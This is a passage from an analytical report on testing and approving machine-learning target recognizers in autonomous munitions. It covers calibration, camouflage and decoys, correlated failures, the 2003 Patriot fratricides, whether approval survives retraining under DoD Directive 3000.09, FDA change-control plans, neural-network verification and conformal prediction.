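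None of these experiments included the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may perform much better on new scenes. But those models run in data centers, so a small munition would have to carry a much smaller model or depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

### Why high confidence is a poor warning

In the Air Force program, the recognizer gave unfamiliar objects high scores. Low scores would be less dangerous, because the munition would then leave those objects alone.

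A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. To check this, testers group objects by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its objects that really are armored vehicles. In the Air Force program, average confidence and accuracy were apparently about 65 percentage points apart.

Calibration can fail even when every object looks familiar. Suppose engineers calibrate the recognizer on equal numbers of armored vehicles and other objects, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is an armored vehicle. The search area in the earlier example has 10 armored vehicles and 500 other objects, so the starting odds are 1 to 50 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 to 1 by 1 to 50 gives odds of 9 to 50, so an object that scores 0.9 there has a probability of about 15 percent of being an armored vehicle.

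Unfamiliar objects can also cause errors. A network trained to recognize armored vehicles learns a boundary between them and everything else, and its score for a picture depends on how far the picture falls to one side. The score does not measure whether the network was trained on anything similar, so a type of farm machine absent from the training data can score highly as an armored vehicle.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods for producing better confidence scores. The scores from every method became less trustworthy as the researchers distorted the test images more heavily. Good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best overall.

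Gaps in a target library can reduce accuracy further when they affect only some vehicle types. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on 10 more types at only one of them, then tested all 40 at the other angle, 45 degrees away. The networks correctly identified 9 percent of the pictures of those 10 types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. They mislabeled 89.5 percent as one of the 30 types trained at both angles. The networks had apparently learned to treat the appearance of the test angle as a clue that the vehicle must be one of those 30.

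Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but the results include only counts of the networks' answers, not their confidence scores, and the networks had no way to answer "unknown." The suggested remedy uses the system's viewing angle, which is known, instead of its confidence. The system can refer a picture to an analyst when the nearest library image comes from a very different angle. A munition without an analyst could call off the attack in that case.

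Engineers can also add a separate detector of unfamiliar input, which might measure how far a picture is from the training pictures in the network's internal representation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares many such detectors on everyday photographs. It scores each detector by how often it ranks an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

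On a large photograph collection, the best detectors that work with an existing network scored above 90 percent when the unfamiliar objects were very different from the familiar ones, but below 80 percent when the two were similar. Scores fell further when the test included familiar objects in altered conditions, which the detectors also tended to flag as unfamiliar. A foreign tractor among armored vehicles, or a known tank in snow, is closer to these harder cases.

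Suppose a detector flags 60 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones. If the munition passes 500 vehicles and 10 are unfamiliar, the detector flags 6 of the 10 and about 25 familiar vehicles. The other 4 unfamiliar vehicles reach the recognizer without a warning.

### Enemies who adapt

Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for a recognizer's weaknesses. Suppose the munition misses 15 percent of armored vehicles in the open and 60 percent of camouflaged ones. If testers camouflage one vehicle in ten, they measure a miss rate of 19.5 percent. An enemy who camouflages eight in ten raises the miss rate to 51 percent without having to find a new weakness.

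Ukrainian experience suggests that such figures are plausible. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged." That is one manufacturer's estimate, not the result of a controlled test. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

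Decoys cause a recognizer to accept false targets rather than miss real ones. If an area holds 10 tanks and 30 decoys, and the recognizer accepts 85 percent of the tanks and 70 percent of the decoys, about 71 percent of the objects it accepts are decoys. The army then wastes munitions on decoys in places the enemy chose.

Altered appearance is the hardest problem to fix with more training. If soldiers disguise military trucks as civilian ones, engineers can train the recognizer to identify the disguised trucks as military, but it will probably then misidentify more civilian trucks as military too.

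Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to design AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" and to test the weapon against adaptive adversaries. A fixed set of test pictures cannot show whether the weapon can withstand an enemy who adapts, so testers would need an opposing team that sees some results and tries again. Even then, they would measure performance only against the methods that team thought of, and a real enemy may think of better ones.

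### Copies that fail together

An army that buys a thousand munitions usually loads the same trained model into all of them. If one copy mistakes a certain kind of trailer for a troop carrier, the others will make the same mistake from a similar angle.

If the army launches 100 munitions, each with a 1 percent chance of striking the wrong object, the average number of wrong strikes is one. The spread around that average depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. For *n* munitions with error probability *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors of any two, the variance of the number of wrong strikes is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

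If the munitions' errors are independent, the number of wrong strikes has a standard deviation of about 1, and the chance of ten or more is less than 1 in 10 million. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.5. If the errors coincide perfectly, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 munitions strike the wrong object. The true correlation depends on how similar the munitions' views are, and testers can measure it only by showing several copies the same kinds of scenes.

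Shared errors also make it less useful to have a second munition confirm the target. If each recognizer mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets and the errors are independent, both will mistake the same vehicle only once in a million. Two copies of one model with nearly the same view will do so almost once in 1,000. Using a different model would help, but possibly less than expected, because the two networks that Shaya compared both relied on the background despite their different designs and pretraining.

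### Weapons and crews acting on one another

Some failures appear only when weapons, crews and other equipment work together. The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior," which includes these failures. The clearest documented case involves hand-written rules and no machine learning.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. The Patriots did well at their main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But their software had classified one of the friendly aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

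The board found that the system's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic response makes sense. In Iraq, however, the nine missiles arrived among about 41,000 coalition flights. A rule that mistook only 1 flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile.

The actual rate was far lower. There were about 60 Patriot units, so the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. Two wrongful firings in that many sightings is a rate of around one in a million, too low for any practical series of live trials to have revealed.

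One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined. The Patriot's criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on missile types from around the world instead of the types Iraq had. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent.

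The aircraft's identification system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have sent a second, simpler signal, but its crew had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it lacked full information about the air traffic.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

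Testing the classification rules, the Tornado's radio or the crew's reaction time separately would not have reproduced this sequence. Having an operator in the loop did not prevent it either, because the crew relied on the same wrong classification. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

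## What does an approval still cover after the model is retrained?

Suppose the munition repeatedly misidentifies grain trailers as troop carriers. Engineers add several thousand pictures of trailers to the training data, retrain the recognizer and load the new parameters into every munition in stock. Officials approved the munition with its old parameters, and Directive 3000.09 does not specify how much the parameters can change before that approval lapses.

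### What the directive requires after a change

A modified weapon must pass both stages of the US Department of Defense's senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval.

The directive does not define "substantially," so whether an approval still covers a retrained model depends largely on how officials first described the weapon. Almost any retrained network would fit the description "a recognizer for armored vehicles," but none would fit if officials had approved one particular file of parameters. A military department that is unsure can ask the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons for advice.

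An approval can also lapse while the model stays the same, because four of the five grounds for lapse concern how and where troops use the weapon. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Similarly, if a munition were approved for open steppe and crews began launching it over villages, its operating environment would have changed without any new software.

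Changes too small for a new senior review still require testing. After initial operational testing, any change must go through verification, validation and tests to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. Testers must identify any new operating states and, where the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation calls for it, test how the weapon behaves in each. The military department that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

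The munition's timer, geographic limit and arming switch are obviously critical safety features, but the directive leaves it unclear whether a low false-target rate is one too. If it isn't, a retrained recognizer that mistakes twice as many buses for targets would not count as degrading a critical safety feature. The monitoring clause should catch the problem, since it concerns confidence that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements, but it might do so only after the new version is in use. A reviewer can remove the ambiguity by having the program office list the false-target rate as a critical safety feature from the start.

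### Fast corrections and slow tests

Before fielding a weapon, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction" of unintended behavior. This is reasonable because an army that needs a year to fix a known fault must either stop using the weapon or accept its mistakes. But every retraining produces an untested recognizer, so testers have to start their 2,995 failure-free trials again.

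In some cases a faster update is worth the risk. Suppose units launch 50 munitions a week, and the trailer fault causes a wrongful strike in 1 launch of 100. If the army keeps launching during an eight-week test of the corrected version, it should expect four wrongful strikes. If it tests for only one week, it should expect half a strike from the old fault. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the hurried version has a worse fault, which causes a wrongful strike in 1 launch of 20 and goes unnoticed for four weeks, that adds one expected strike, for a total of 1.5. On these figures the hurried update is better until the chance of a worse fault reaches 35 percent. This calculation favors the longer test, because it assumes that test would catch every new fault.

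An army may be able to keep using the approved recognizer while testers evaluate the retrained one. Until they finish, it can raise the recognizer's confidence threshold or forbid launches over farmland. It will miss some targets for a few weeks, but the recognizer's errors will still be the ones testers have already measured.

The directive settles part of the conflict. The senior review can be waived for urgent military need, but on paper the testing requirements in section 3 still apply. How much testing is "appropriate" for a change remains a matter of judgment.

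### The state transition matrix

Under the directive's most specific provision on change, the whole weapon may need further operational testing if its "state transition matrix" changes. This matrix describes the system's ability to move from one operating state to another.

| From | To search | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Yes, on entering the box | No | Yes |
| Search | Already there | Yes, if an object scores at least *t* | Yes, when time runs out |
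| Attack | No | Already there | Yes, until the warhead arms |

This works well for conventional software. If a programmer adds a mode that lets the munition attack during transit, an answer changes from "No" to "Yes," and testers know what to examine.

Retraining doesn't change any entry in the matrix. The munition still moves from search to attack when an object scores at least *t*, but different objects now reach that score. Testers who compare the matrix before and after the update would find no difference, even if the munition now attacks trailers instead of tanks.

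The directive's glossary defines an operating state as any "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system," which could include the model's parameters. Each retrained version would then be a new operating state and would need its own tests. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as calling for new testing when machine learning changes the operating state, but this has a practical effect only if reviewers count the parameters as part of that state. They would still need to limit which changes require new tests, since each camera frame also changes the system's status.

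Testers could instead replace each "Yes" with a probability, such as the chance that a munition searching for targets will attack when a bus comes into view. The matrix would then show the effects of retraining, if it had separate entries for buses, trailers and tanks, in sun and in snow. Filling in those entries requires a full comparison of the models from before and after retraining.

### 300 errors fixed, 200 added

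Suppose testers run the old and new recognizers on the same 10,000 objects. The old one is right on 9,500 and the new one on 9,600, so accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 percent. The new one corrects 300 of the old one's errors but gets 200 objects wrong that the old one got right, so half of its 400 errors are new.

The two accuracy figures don't show how many errors were corrected and how many were introduced. The same one-point rise could come from 100 corrections and no new errors, or from 500 corrections and 400 new errors. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 300 corrections to 200 new errors only about once in 100,000 such comparisons, so the improvement is very likely real. But the new version isn't necessarily safer, as a breakdown by type of object can show.

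| Objects in the test | Number | Old errors | Corrected | Newly wrong | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armored vehicles | 2,000 | 400 | 260 | 10 | 150 |
| All other objects | 8,000 | 100 | 40 | 190 | 250 |
| Buses, included in the row above | 500 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

In this example, the new recognizer misses far fewer tanks, but its false-target rate has risen from 1.25 to about 3.1 percent overall and from 1 to 17 percent for buses. On a road with 20 buses, the old version would mistake one for a target about once in five missions, while the new version would mistake three or four per mission.

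A regression test of a learned component therefore has to run the old and retrained versions on the same cases. The report should give separate counts of corrections and new errors, for misses and for false targets, within each object type and condition that matters. The reviewer should also get the pictures that the old version got right and the retrained one got wrong, because seeing 80 buses photographed from the same angle suggests a cause that can't be seen in the total.

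The old threshold needs checking too. A retrained network may spread its scores differently, so a threshold of 0.95 can let through more objects than it did before. If a legal reviewer approved the munition on condition that the threshold stay locked at 0.95, the crew could meet that condition and still be using a less selective weapon.

### Why retrained models lose old abilities

Software companies faced this problem well before armies did. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues at Google described how successive versions of a model change many predictions without any net gain, which they called churn. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues used the term "negative flips" for the harmful changes, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Their method trains the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on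 examples the old one classified correctly, which makes negative flips rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Flips also affect the people who use the system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse, because users have learned when to distrust the old version and the new one fails in different cases. For example, a commander who has learned that a munition makes errors over farmland would have no reason to keep the updated version away from bus routes, even if its errors now occur there.

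A more severe loss can occur when engineers train an existing network further on new pictures only. Training changes the parameters that stored what the network learned earlier, and errors on the old pictures are no longer penalized. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues reduced it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) by estimating which parameters mattered most for earlier tasks and making those harder to change. If engineers kept the old pictures, they can also mix them into the new training data.

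Forgetting still occurs in newer detectors. In recent European Defence Fund tests, extra training improved a detector's performance on aerial frames but worsened it on frames filmed from the ground. An army that retrains its munition each month on the previous month's footage could similarly lose winter performance over the summer and not notice until it snows.

### Change control plans for medical AI

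The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes to AI before they happen. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the agency authorizes both, the company can make the planned changes without asking for permission again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

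The protocol must state the pass criteria in advance. If a retrained model fails them and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the old model in place. The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original, to prevent a slow decline. If each version were compared only with the previous one and allowed to be one point worse, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them failing.

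The guidance gives examples of what a plan does and doesn't cover. A company with software for examining skin lesions may use its plan to extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a thermal camera. Another company retrains its ventilator software but has to establish the right answers by a different method than planned, so it probably needs a new authorization even though the plan included the retraining.

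These distinctions apply fairly well to the munition. A plan could cover retraining on new pictures of the same vehicles from the same camera, but it would not cover a thermal camera, a new class of target, or a switch from labels by trained analysts to labels by drone crews. Switching labelers would make the test results depend on a different standard for what counts as correct.

Plans are optional, and so far most companies have not used them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, says that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorized it with.

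In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognize a lung disease from scans. Some of them work for its maker. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 44.6 percent of those cases, up from 41.0 percent, and correctly cleared 88.0 percent of the other patients, up from 86.6 percent.

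The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the update corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two new errors. The study reports a p-value of 1.00 from a paired statistical test, but the test apparently compared how often each version flagged a patient, which was 63 times for both, rather than how often each was right. Testing the eight corrections against the two new errors would give a p-value of about 0.11.

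Under the plan, the new version passed if the study could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points in either kind of accuracy. The same margin would allow a munition's false-target rate to rise from 1 percent to almost 11 percent. A weapon's plan would need far tighter limits, set separately for buses, ambulances and other objects that matter most.

A similar plan for weapons would also need confirmed correct answers to check the retrained model against, which medicine has and armies often lack. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 percent of the Fibresolve patients, so the researchers could be fairly sure of the correct diagnoses. A munition destroys itself and its target, and the wreck may be behind enemy lines, so it can be hard to confirm what was hit. An enemy can also change how its equipment looks to defeat the new version, which doesn't happen with lung disease. And a medical company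 that departs from its plan risks seizure of its product or a court injunction, whereas the Pentagon would have to enforce the plan on itself.

### Aviation rules and approval by version

European aviation rules classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. If an aircraft's safety depended on a neural network, retraining the network would be hard to call a minor change if the new version failed 200 cases the old one got right.

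The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began cautiously with learning systems. NASA researchers noted in 2021 that its first guidance was for supervised models trained offline, meaning on labeled examples and before use. That guidance relied heavily on developers showing that their data were correct, complete and representative. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency has since proposed rules for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, covering both supervised and unsupervised learning. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt these general rules to each branch of aviation. A munition that selects its own target has more autonomy than either kind of AI, so weapons reviewers could borrow EASA's methods but would have no ready-made standard to apply.

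Versioned approval is stricter and simpler. Officials approve one exact combination of parameters, threshold, software and sensor, and any new combination needs a new decision. They also specify what would reopen an approval even if the weapon has not changed, such as a rise in near misses or in the share of objects unlike those in the training images.

| Approach | What officials approve | What brings a change back to them | What it would need in a weapon |
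|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plan | A version, a list of future changes and the tests each must pass | A change that is off the list or made by another method | Limits on new errors for each type of object, and fresh test footage hidden from developers |
| Aviation design approval | A model trained before use, with evidence about its data | A change with an appreciable effect on safety | A definition of "appreciable" for false targets, and an authority outside the program office |
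| Versioned approval | One exact combination of model, threshold, software and sensor | Any new version, or a warning sign from the field | Reviewers who can decide in days, and a record of the version in each munition |

The directive's wording would already allow a change control plan. A weapon needs a new senior review only when it falls outside the scope of its previous approval, and officials set that scope. They could approve the munition and its retraining on the same classes of vehicle, provided each version passes named tests. This would be much clearer than leaving a program office to decide afterwards whether the retrained network differs substantially from the old one.

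The main difficulty in retesting each retrained version is getting enough test data. An army that updates monthly and wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 each time needs about 36,000 labeled examples of civilian vehicles a year for a single set of conditions. It can reuse old footage, but developers gradually learn what is in it, so the test gets easier to pass even if the weapon hasn't improved. Repeated testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable version passes by luck. If 12 versions in a row have error rates exactly at the limit, and the test wrongly passes such a version 5 percent of the time, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass.

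### Updates between flights and at the front

The best-known American example of rapid change is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software flew in mock dogfights. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in April 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The number of lines changed doesn't measure how often the teams retrained a model or how much its behavior changed.

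The X-62A program does show that engineers can revise flight-critical software faster than older certification practice would have allowed. But the program had protections that a fielded munition lacks. Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could switch the AI off, though DARPA says they never needed to during the dogfights. The X-62A was also an experimental aircraft on a test range, where a bad update would most likely have ruined a flight rather than killed civilians.

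Ukrainian drone makers work in cycles of weeks or months because Russian jamming and camouflage change about as fast. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar describes developers training small models on small data sets. These models fit on cheap onboard chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when conditions change. But small sets of training images cover less of the battlefield, so a version that suits last month's front may work poorly on the next one.

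The makers publish little about how they test each version, so outsiders can't tell how many old abilities the drones lose with each update. Many of these drones use AI only to follow a target that an operator has already chosen. If an update makes the tracking worse, the drone will usually miss. If an update makes a recognizer that selects targets worse, the drone could go to a different vehicle, so the pace of Ukrainian updates is weaker evidence for the munition than it first appears.

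### Learning during the mission

The Department of Defense's testing guidebook calls learning in use "dynamic learning" and describes it as not yet widespread. Test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested. As it keeps learning, its performance may drift below what is needed, or it may lose nearly everything from its original training. The danger is greatest when ordinary missions leave out rare but important situations, as when a munition flies over empty steppe and gets no practice with ambulances.

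The guidebook also counts not using dynamic learning as a possible risk, since an enemy can exploit a weapon that always responds the same way. To show how such learning can go wrong, it describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This helps the vehicle avoid branches but may also keep it off usable dirt roads. The munition could make a similar mistake about the color of tanks, and no one would be aboard to notice.

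A recognizer that adjusts itself during a mission is hard to fit into Directive 3000.09. After initial operational testing, the directive requires appropriate verification and testing of "any further changes to the system." If new parameters count as a change, the recognizer can't comply. Officials could reply that they approved the learning procedure, which hasn't changed, but then they would need evidence about every recognizer the procedure might produce, including those an enemy could bring about by showing the system misleading objects.

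The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. It also asks whether all devices will receive the same update or each will adapt to its own site. For munitions, separate adaptation would make it less likely that a hundred copies fail together, but the army would have a hundred different recognizers, none of them tested in their adapted form.

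Some forms of learning are easier to approve. The munition could record footage for engineers to use after the mission, with no effect on the current flight, or it could learn only how to adjust the camera's exposure. Designers could also require both a learning recognizer and a frozen, tested one to accept a target before an attack, so that the learning recognizer can veto attacks but never add them. Given the same pictures, this pair can't accept a bus that the frozen recognizer would have rejected. But the learning recognizer can still veto real tanks, and a munition that passes up a tank keeps searching and flies over more buses.

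## Can the behavior of a learned component be bounded without testing every case?

Reviewers can try to keep the camera-guided munition from striking a bus by limiting what its recognizer outputs, for instance by asking for proof that no bus will score above the threshold. This makes a wrong strike less likely. They can also assume that the recognizer may output anything and limit what the munition can do as a result, which caps the damage if a wrong strike happens. Reviews often confuse these two limits. For example, a program office may show that the munition cannot attack outside its assigned area without showing what it will hit inside that area.

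### Proofs about a network

Formal verification replaces test cases with a mathematical proof. Engineers specify a set of inputs and a property that the network's output must have for every input in the set. A program called a solver then proves the property for the whole set, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, so developers trained 45 small neural networks that could replace it and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters,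 which left infinitely many possible encounters untested.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new solver to check ten properties of these networks. Two of the properties were that a network will never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. The solver proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours of computing. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on four more. It also found a fault in one network, whose advice in one encounter contradicted the original table.

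The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300, and each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once the units that output zero are known, the rest is linear arithmetic, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so solvers have to rule out most of them without examining each one.

A solver can bound a network's output for infinitely many inputs by splitting them into a few cases. Suppose a small network's input, *x*, lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs max(0, *x*), another outputs max(0, −*x*), and the network adds the two. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2. That is too loose to prove that the sum stays below 1.5, so the solver considers two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the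 sum is again at most 1. The sum therefore stays below 1.5 for every input.

The leading solvers now do this on graphics processors, computing quick bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what these solvers can handle. The last column counts both proofs and counterexamples.

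| Network | What the solver had to prove or disprove | Cases settled by the winning solver |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | A given picture keeps its label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | The detector still finds the object after small changes to the picture | 66 of 72 |
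| Two small vision transformers | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Three road-sign recognizers | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

Three solvers settled every ACAS Xu case within a limit of 116 seconds per case, so problems that took days in 2017 are now routine. Size alone no longer rules out a proof, as the classifier with 138 million parameters shows. High accuracy on ordinary tests does not guarantee that a proof is possible, since two of the road-sign recognizers were more than 95 percent accurate on German signs and the solver could not prove a single case.

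Solvers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the solver in fourth place. A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than the winner, but it was penalized for ten answers on other problems. The team that built the winning solver also proposed the transformer cases and had mostly removed those with known counterexamples, so these cases could not settle whether ACT's proofs were sound. A reviewer should therefore ask for a proof that a separate program can check, which the competition's organizers hope to require eventually.

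Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, labeled 83.5 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. The winning solver proved that 66.0 percent would also keep the correct label under such changes. When engineers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, those figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

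### The missing definition of a bus

Engineers can write down the set of all ACAS Xu encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, because each encounter consists of five numbers with known ranges, but nobody can do the same for all images of civilian vehicles. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) points out that most verification research avoids this problem. A set that allowed every pixel to take any value would consist almost entirely of meaningless static, and it would also include every picture of a tank.

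Most proofs about images therefore concern local robustness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines this as keeping the same label for every picture whose pixels each differ from those of a given picture by at most a small amount ε. For the munition, engineers could take a photograph of a bus and prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel would push the photograph's score above the threshold. The proof would cover an enormous number of pictures, but they would all show the same bus from the same place in almost the same light.

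The camera movements in the competition were similarly small, about a hundredth of a millimeter. A munition flying at 40 meters per second covers that distance in a quarter of a microsecond. Proofs of this kind can rule out errors caused by some small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels, but they don't cover a view from ten degrees farther around the bus or a view of a different bus.

A picture generator can take the place of the missing definition. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a simulator as the specification, so that a proof would cover every picture the simulator could produce, and demonstrates this on a toy version of a self-driving car's vision system. *Generate and Verify* (2020) similarly builds a space of meaningful settings from which a generator makes pictures, and verifies a network over infinitely many of those pictures.

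An image generator turns a problem with thousands of pixels into one with a few inputs. The 2026 competition included generators that use five numbers to draw a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the winning solver settled 20 of 21 cases, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. For the munition, the numbers might be the viewing angle, distance, brightness and color of a bus. But the proof covers only buses that the generator can draw, so it would not cover a bus with snow on its roof if the generator can't draw snow. Testers would have to compare the generator's images with real footage, as they would for any other simulator.

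Solvers are likely to keep improving quickly. Two people built the competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, using an AI coding agent for two months. Faster solvers will allow proofs about larger networks and larger changes, but someone still has to define the pictures that a proof should cover.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs only a sample of labeled pictures that engineers did not use in training, so they don't have to define a bus. It works with any model and doesn't require retraining.

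Suppose the munition may attack only when this set excludes "civilian." Engineers run 999 civilian vehicles through the recognizer and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To allow at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly excluding "civilian," they set the threshold at the 990th score. If the next civilian vehicle comes from the same pool as the 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of wrongly excluding "civilian" is 10 in 1,000. In general, with *n* examples and an allowed error of *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

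For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers would set the threshold at the highest of the 999 scores. This requires less data than the 2,995 error-free trials needed to show the same rate with 95 percent confidence, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the samples of 999 vehicles that engineers might have drawn. For the sample they did draw, there is a 37 percent chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 1,000. They would need 2,995 vehicles to reduce that chance to 5 percent, so for the same confidence, conformal prediction needs as many vehicles as direct testing needs trials.

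The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new vehicle and those in the sample could trade places without changing the probabilities. A different season or camera breaks this assumption, as does an enemy who chooses what the camera records. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on images like those in the calibration sample but failed when the type of image or the mix of diagnoses changed. For the munition, the guarantee would still hold if the ratio of tanks to civilian vehicles changed, because engineers set the threshold using only civilian vehicles, but it might not hold if the ratio of buses to cars changed.

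Suppose 5 percent of the sample are buses, and the recognizer mistakes 15 percent of buses and 0.26 percent of everything else for targets. The average error is 1 percent, as promised. Near a bus depot, where half the vehicles are buses, it would be 7.6 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that one group can get more protection than promised while another gets less. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the standard method on a mix of 90 percent ordinary and 10 percent altered pictures. The method met its 90 percent target on average but fell short on the kind of pictures the model often got wrong.

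Engineers can limit the error rate for each group they name beforehand. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a general form of this approach. For the munition, they could calculate a separate threshold for each group, such as buses, ambulances and tractors, then apply the highest one to every vehicle, so the recognizer would not need to know which group a vehicle belongs to. An error limit of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 examples of each group, and the highest threshold may cause the munition to miss many tanks.

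No list of groups can cover every situation. It might omit, for example, an ambulance at dusk with its rear doors open. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without assumptions about how the cases are distributed.

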